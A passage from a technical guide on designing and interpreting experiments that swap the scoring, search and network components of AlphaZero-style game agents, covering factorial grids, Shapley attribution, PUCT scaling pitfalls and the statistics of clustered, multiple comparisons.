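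When the true rules are available, a tester can replace the learned model with a simulator, as Hamrick and colleagues did when they tested generalisation in trained agents. If the agent plays the safe move with its own model and the sharp one with the simulator, the model's predictions are a likely cause of the difference. But the swap can also change the priors and values. MuZero computes these from hidden states, so the agent has to encode each simulated position afresh, and the resulting hidden state may differ from the one its model would have predicted. Before attributing the difference to the predicted consequences of a move, the tester should compare the policy and value outputs on the encoded and predicted versions of the same position.

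## How should a swap experiment be designed and read?

Most of the swaps described so far changed one part of an agent at a time. A fuller experiment tests every combination of the scoring, search and network variants and measures the same preference each time. It has six steps, and the first three come before any run.

1. Define the preference and collect comparable positions that offer both kinds of option.
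2. Fix the answer key, which gives the true result and the label of every relevant move.
3. Choose at least two settings for each part.
4. Run every combination on the same positions.
5. Check that each swap changed only its own part.
6. Repeat with new random seeds and separately trained networks.

### Before the first run

In an experiment testing whether an agent prefers safe moves, the definition of "safe" must not depend on the agent. In a solved game, the experimenter could call a winning move safe if, whatever the opponent replies, most of the moves then available to the agent keep the win, and sharp if only one does. An exact solver can apply this rule. If the experimenter instead called a move sharp whenever the agent's network gave varied evaluations after it, swapping the network would change the labels. The measured rate of safe moves could then change even if the agent played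 exactly as before.

Each main test position should offer a safe move and a sharp move with the same true result, so that neither choice is a mistake. A second set of positions, in which only one of the two moves is correct, measures skill.

The experimenter should also set some positions aside for the final test. In *When Search Teaches Style*, the paper on the tactical aid in Gomoku and Go, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) treated rotated and reflected copies as the same position. They kept each family of related positions within one of three sets, for development, validation or the final test. They froze their code and hypotheses before opening the final test, which they opened only once. Without such a rule, an experimenter could easily keep adjusting the positions until the expected preference appears.

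The suspected causes should determine which alternative settings are tested. If the priors may be outweighing the values, the experiment needs a much larger search budget or a different rule for the final move. Three or four budgets are better than two, because accuracy can fall as well as rise with more search.

### Running every combination

Two settings for each of three parts give eight combinations, and three settings give 27. In *AlphaCNOT*, Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues (2026) ran a grid of 32 combinations of network width, number of simulations and reward. Their AlphaZero-style agent tries to rebuild a quantum circuit from as few CNOT gates as possible. A CNOT gate flips one quantum bit depending on another, and it is a major source of errors on current hardware.

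The "informed" reward scores every step by how close the circuit has come to its target. The "mixed" reward does this for the first half of training, then rewards only reaching the target. The table averages their results for five-bit circuits over the four network widths.

| Simulations | Gates, informed reward | Gates, mixed reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.93 | 9.89 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8.48 | 8.28 | 0.20 |
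| 50 | 8.46 | 8.20 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 8.40 | 8.11 | 0.29 |

Comparing the rewards with only one simulation would have shown almost no difference. The reward matters more when the agent searches, which only a grid of rewards and search budgets can show. However, the grid measures quality rather than preference, and it doesn't include the spread between repeated training runs. Each agent also trained with its own search budget, so the differences include what the networks learned from the search.

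Wu ran six short sets of KataGo training runs, each leaving out one group of techniques, and estimated how much longer training would take without that group. The factors ranged from 1.25 to 1.65, and multiplying them gives a total speed-up of about 9.1. That total is right only if each group helps by the same factor whether or not the others are present. No run left out two groups together, so the results can't test this assumption.

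### An example with eight combinations

An invented agent plays the safe move in 70% of the test positions. The experimenter has one alternative setting for each part.

| Parts changed | Safe moves | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 |
| Search | 55% | 15 |
| Scoring | 60% | 10 |
| Network | 60% | 10 |
| Search and scoring | 50% | 20 |
| Search and network | 50% | 20 |
| Scoring and network | 35% | 35 |
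| All three | 25% | 45 |

Taken singly, the search looks most important. But the three separate drops add up to only 35 points, while changing everything gives 45.

Shapley values can divide the whole 45 points among the three parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation among several players. The method changes the parts one after another and credits each with the extra drop it produces. Because that credit depends on the order of the changes, the method averages each part's credit over all six orders.

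| Order of change | Search | Scoring | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, scoring, network | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Search, network, scoring | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Scoring, search, network | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Scoring, network, search | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Network, search, scoring | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Network, scoring, search | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| **Average** | **11.7** | **16.7** | **16.7** |

The search is now the least important part. The ranking changes because scoring and network together lower the rate by 35 points, 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. The search has an interaction of −5 with each of the other parts, and a further 5 points appear only when all three change. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the parts involved:

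$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Search} &= 15 - 2.5 - 2.5 + 1.7 = 11.7\\
\text{Scoring} &= 10 + 7.5 - 2.5 + 1.7 = 16.7
\end{aligned}
$$

The calculation for the network is the same as for the scoring.

A developer who can change only one thing in the existing agent should change the search, as the single swaps correctly indicate. To get the rate below 40%, a developer should change both the scoring and the network. Unlike either summary, the full table shows this directly.

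Neither summary proves that the preference comes from one part. The results of single swaps depend on which agent counts as the original. Starting from the agent with all three changes, restoring the old search raises the rate by 10 points, while restoring the old scoring or the old network raises it by 25, so the search now looks least important, even though the eight numbers are the same. Shapley values avoid this dependence, but the equal split is a convention, and the average includes combinations that nobody may want to run. Both summaries also depend on the alternatives chosen. A change from 100 to 10,000 simulations may have a much larger effect than one from 100 to 200.

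An interaction doesn't prove that two parts affect each other inside the agent. Suppose the safe move leads by 0.05 in a position, and the new scoring and the new network each raise the sharp move's value by 0.03. The choice changes only when both are swapped in, even though their effects on the value simply add up. The experimenter should therefore save each move's value, prior and visit count along with the choice.

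### Did the swap change only its own part?

This check needs measurements to confirm both that the swapped part changed and that the rest did not. When Li and colleagues switched on their hard aid for the unaided Gomoku agent, the share of visits going to correct tactical moves rose from 5% to 66.5%, while the network's outputs did not change. They also confirmed that the configurations of the agents they trained differed only in the settings for the aid.

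An experimenter can do the same for other swaps by running the network on a fixed list of positions before and after each swap. A new search setting should leave all the network's outputs unchanged, and so should a new scoring rule if the program recomputes values from separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Identical outputs don't show that the search is unchanged, though, because a scoring rule can alter the search without changing the network.

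### Doubling every score changes the search

Multiplying all scores by a positive number $k$ doesn't change which moves are best, but PUCT's exploration bonus doesn't grow with the scores. The sum for each move becomes

$$kQ(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,B(s,a) = k\left[Q(s,a) + \frac{c_{\text{puct}}}{k}\,B(s,a)\right]$$

where $B$ is the prior multiplied by the visit term. The $k$ outside the bracket affects every move equally, so it can't change which sum is highest. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving the exploration constant.

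In explanation C of the dice game, doubling the scores would lower the crossover from about 8,100 simulations to 2,025. An agent running 3,000 simulations would then switch from the safe move to the sharp one, and an auditor might attribute the switch to the scoring when only the balance between values and priors had changed.

The fix is to multiply $c_{\text{puct}}$ by $k$ as well, along with any other setting measured in units of score. For example, KataGo gives an unvisited move the average value of the current position minus up to 0.2, and this reduction must double if the scores double. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change how visited moves compare with each other, but it shifts them relative to unvisited moves that start at a fixed value such as 0 or −1.

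Many new scoring rules do more than multiply utilities by a constant. For example, KataGo's points bonus widens the range of utilities from ±1 to almost ±1.4. Dividing by 1.4 restores the original range but not the original spread of values within a particular search. When every move wins, ordinary scoring gives the moves nearly equal values, so nearly all the spread comes from the bonus.

One control is to run the new scoring with several exploration constants, such as the original value, half of it and twice it. A second is a placebo swap, which doubles every score and changes nothing else. If the placebo alone lowers the rate of safe moves by 8 points, a 10-point drop under a new rule is weak evidence that the rule itself has an effect.

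### Programs that normalise their values

Some programs rescale $Q$ before adding the bonus. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, show that in UCT this is equivalent to choosing an exploration constant. If the program subtracts a lower bound $L$ and divides by the distance to an upper bound $H$, then choosing the move with the highest

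$$\frac{Q(s,a) - L}{H - L} + \text{bonus}$$

is the same as choosing the one with the highest $Q(s,a) + (H-L) \times \text{bonus}$. The algebra also holds for PUCT. MuZero takes the lowest and highest values in the current search tree as its bounds, so doubling the scores doubles $H-L$ and has no effect on the search. In such a program, an experimenter who "corrects" $c_{\text{puct}}$ for the new scale introduces the very error the correction was meant to prevent.

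Normalisation can also mislead, because a rule that lowers the score for crushing defeats can change the choice between two moves that never lead to one. Suppose the values in a tree run from −0.6 to 0.6, and the safe and sharp moves are worth 0.40 and 0.42. The normalised gap is 0.02/1.2, or about 0.017. If the new rule stretches the range to 2.4 without changing the value of either move, the gap halves and the sharp move needs about four times as many simulations to take the lead.

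Programs also differ in which values they use to set the scale. *Beyond Games* reports that several authors use the minimum and maximum seen so far, so the scale can change during a search. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes a version that normalises the values of the moves at each position to between −1 and 1. With only two moves, the better one gets 1 and the worse one −1, whether they differ by 0.02 or by 0.5. According to the paper, this can make the search favour the leading move more than standard UCT does.

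Schmöcker and colleagues recommend an exploration constant of twice the standard deviation of all values in the tree, because the standard deviation is less sensitive to extreme values than the range. They chose this constant for playing performance, and a scoring swap could still affect exploration through it. The experimenter should record the scale used in each search and, if the swap changes it, repeat the test with the scale fixed at its value before the swap.

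### What else comes with a new network?

A new network may rank the moves in the same order as the old one but with more or less confidence. If the priors in explanation C were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the crossover would fall from 8,100 simulations to 900. Differences in confidence can be large in practice. In the Go experiment by Li and colleagues, the unaided network's policy was on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 40 moves, while the hard-aid network's was about as uncertain as an even choice among 20.

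To test whether sharpness explains a changed preference, the experimenter can raise each prior to the power $1/T$, rescale them to sum to 1, and choose $T$ so that both networks are equally uncertain on average. A $T$ of about 3.4 turns priors of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0.4. The unadjusted result still matters, because sharpness is part of what the network learned. If the preference changes only without the adjustment, the swap has changed how strongly the priors favour certain moves more than which moves they favour.

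The value output needs a similar check, because halving all of a network's values has the same effect on PUCT as doubling the exploration constant.

Swapping the network in KataGo also changes the utility calculation, because the program centres its points bonus on the margin the network predicts. Two networks that predict different margins therefore assign different utilities to the same final result, which can reverse a choice. To separate this effect from the network's other effects, the experimenter can record one network's predicted margins and use them with both networks.

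### Parts outside their training conditions

A swapped part may have to work in positions that did not come up in its training. For example, a new scoring rule can lead the search into positions that the old agent avoided, where the network's estimates may be poor. The result then mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of the network's errors.

Cossio and colleagues found a clear reversal of this kind. On random circuits with eight quantum bits, a version of their agent that may leave the bits in any order needed 22.2 gates on average, against 23.2 for PermRowCol, a conventional algorithm. On circuits taken from an optimisation problem, the agent needed 12.9 and PermRowCol 11.0, so testing on only one set would have given the wrong ranking for the other. They attribute the agent's difficulty with simple circuits to its training, which was mainly on complex ones.

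A larger search budget can reveal errors in a learned component in the same way. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* reports that MuZero's learned model of Go still worked well in searches of 10 seconds, although training searches took about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, the gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

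The experimenter can record the positions each combination's search evaluates and check a sample of the evaluations with a solver. Where no solver exists, comparing the evaluations of positions and their mirror images can at least reveal inconsistencies. The experimenter can also train the network briefly under the new combination and report the results before and after. If the preference changes again, unfamiliar positions probably influenced the first result, though the extra training may also have introduced a new preference.

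Some networks suit swap experiments better than others. Wu trained KataGo on many board sizes and rule sets, occasionally with komi far from the usual value. About 5% of games began with unusual openings, and another 5% gave Black extra moves. This variety should make KataGo's estimates more reliable when a swap produces odd positions, but it does not protect the network fully, since KataGo has lost to circular attacks.

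### Stronger play or a different preference?

Wu notes that strong players in many games favour simple options when winning and seek complications when losing. Suppose an agent plays the safe move 80% of the time when ahead and 40% when behind. If it is ahead in half of its positions, it plays the safe move 60% of the time overall. A stronger agent with the same habits might be ahead in 80% of its positions, which would raise its overall rate to 72%. The stronger agent would appear more cautious by 12 percentage points in the game records, although both agents are equally cautious in the same situation.

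Fixed test positions remove this effect because both agents face the same situations. Strength can still matter if the safe and sharp moves differ in quality, so the main test uses moves with equal results.

Even then, a weak agent may avoid a sharp move because it misses the one continuation that wins. Suppose a new network raises accuracy on the skill positions from 80% to 90% and lowers the rate of safe moves from 70% to 60%. To check whether strength explains the drop, the experimenter can compare earlier and later versions of the original network. If the same gain in accuracy usually lowers their rate of safe moves by 9 points, strength could explain nearly all of the drop. If it lowers their rate by only 1 point, the new network probably has a different preference.

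Equalising strength by giving the better network fewer simulations is less useful, because it adds a search swap to the network swap.

### Hidden parts

Game programs often contain other components that choose moves or end games. An experiment that doesn't account for them can attribute their effects to the wrong part.

| Hidden part | How it can mislead | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Opening book (stored early moves) | The agent plays the same moves whatever its network or search | Start from positions outside the book |
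| Endgame table (stored exact results) | Exact results replace the network's values, so a network swap seems to have no effect | Switch it off or report those positions separately |
| Resignation threshold | Games end before a slow win or stubborn defence can appear | Play every game to the end |
| Tree reuse | A search inherits visits from an earlier search, perhaps with other settings | Clear the tree before each test position |

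Tree reuse can create a preference. The agent keeps many simulations after a reply it predicted and few after one it didn't, so it searches less in games with many unexpected replies.

A program may follow different, less visible rules in match play and in training. When Wu tested KataGo against other programs, it resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 2%, used a lower confidence bound to choose moves, and added some randomness in the first 20 turns. In training it never resigned, but it searched less once the losing side's estimated chance had stayed below 5% for five turns in a row. When the value output helps set the search budget in this way, a network that overrates lost positions also gets more simulations in them. To swap only the network, the experimenter has to fix the budget.

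### How much evidence is enough?

Because every combination is tested on the same positions, the experimenter can compare choices position by position. Suppose a new search setting lowers the number of safe moves from 140 to 110 in 200 positions. If the choice changed from safe to sharp in 40 positions and from sharp to safe in 10, the drop is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4. Treating the two sets of choices as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.8. The pairing also shows that the new setting made the agent more cautious in 10 positions, which can't be seen from the totals.

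Both figures assume that the positions are independent, and positions from the same game rarely are. With $m$ positions per game and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the 200 positions come from 20 games, with 10 from each, and the correlation is 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The sample is then equivalent to about 54 independent positions, and the standard error of the drop rises from 3.4 to 6.5 points. Taking one position from each of 200 games would avoid most of this increase.

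Results also cluster at a larger scale, by training run. Suppose networks trained with identical settings differ in their rate of safe moves with a standard deviation of 8 points. Two networks would then typically differ by about 11 points through chance in training, and testing more positions would not reduce this. With five networks on each side, the standard error of the difference falls to about 5 points. Repeated training is therefore necessary for a claim about an architecture or a training method, though not for a claim about one particular network.

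For *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings and different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have been mistaken for those of two different algorithms. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Andrew Patterson and colleagues, warns that the scale of modern experiments often conflicts with the need for sound statistical evidence. This conflict arises in network-swap experiments because each additional data point requires another training run.

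In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages. They also favour the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of results. This keeps a few extreme runs from distorting a comparison of performance, but it is less suitable for measuring preferences. If two networks in ten strongly prefer safe moves and the rest do not, those two may be the main finding, so the experimenter should show every run.

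A bootstrap can produce intervals that account for the clustering. It resamples training runs with replacement, then games within each run, and recalculates all eight rates and both summaries, repeating the process thousands of times. In the eight-combination example, the 5-point gap between the Shapley values for search and scoring would have a standard error of about 4.9 with 100 independent positions per combination. Pairing might reduce that error, while clustering would raise it, so 100 positions could easily be too few to settle the ranking.

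Li and colleagues planned to resample in this way, first by training run and then by family of positions. However, three runs per setting were too few, since a bootstrap can draw only ten different sets from them, and they reported the rates without intervals. They judged the rates against the spread between agents before training, which was at most 1.1 points. This spread is a weak substitute for intervals because it leaves out the variation that training adds. In their matched test, the unaided agent's rate rose to 5.5% early in training and then fell to zero.

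Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Three parts with two settings each give seven effects to test: one for each part, one for the interaction between each pair, and one for the interaction among all three. If none of these effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 30%. Testing all seven for four kinds of preference would raise it to 76%.

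Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects declared real. Li and colleagues used Holm's correction for their main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg for the secondary ones, and decided which were which before opening the final test. An experimenter who chooses the main comparison after seeing all seven effects has in practice tested all seven, and should correct for them.
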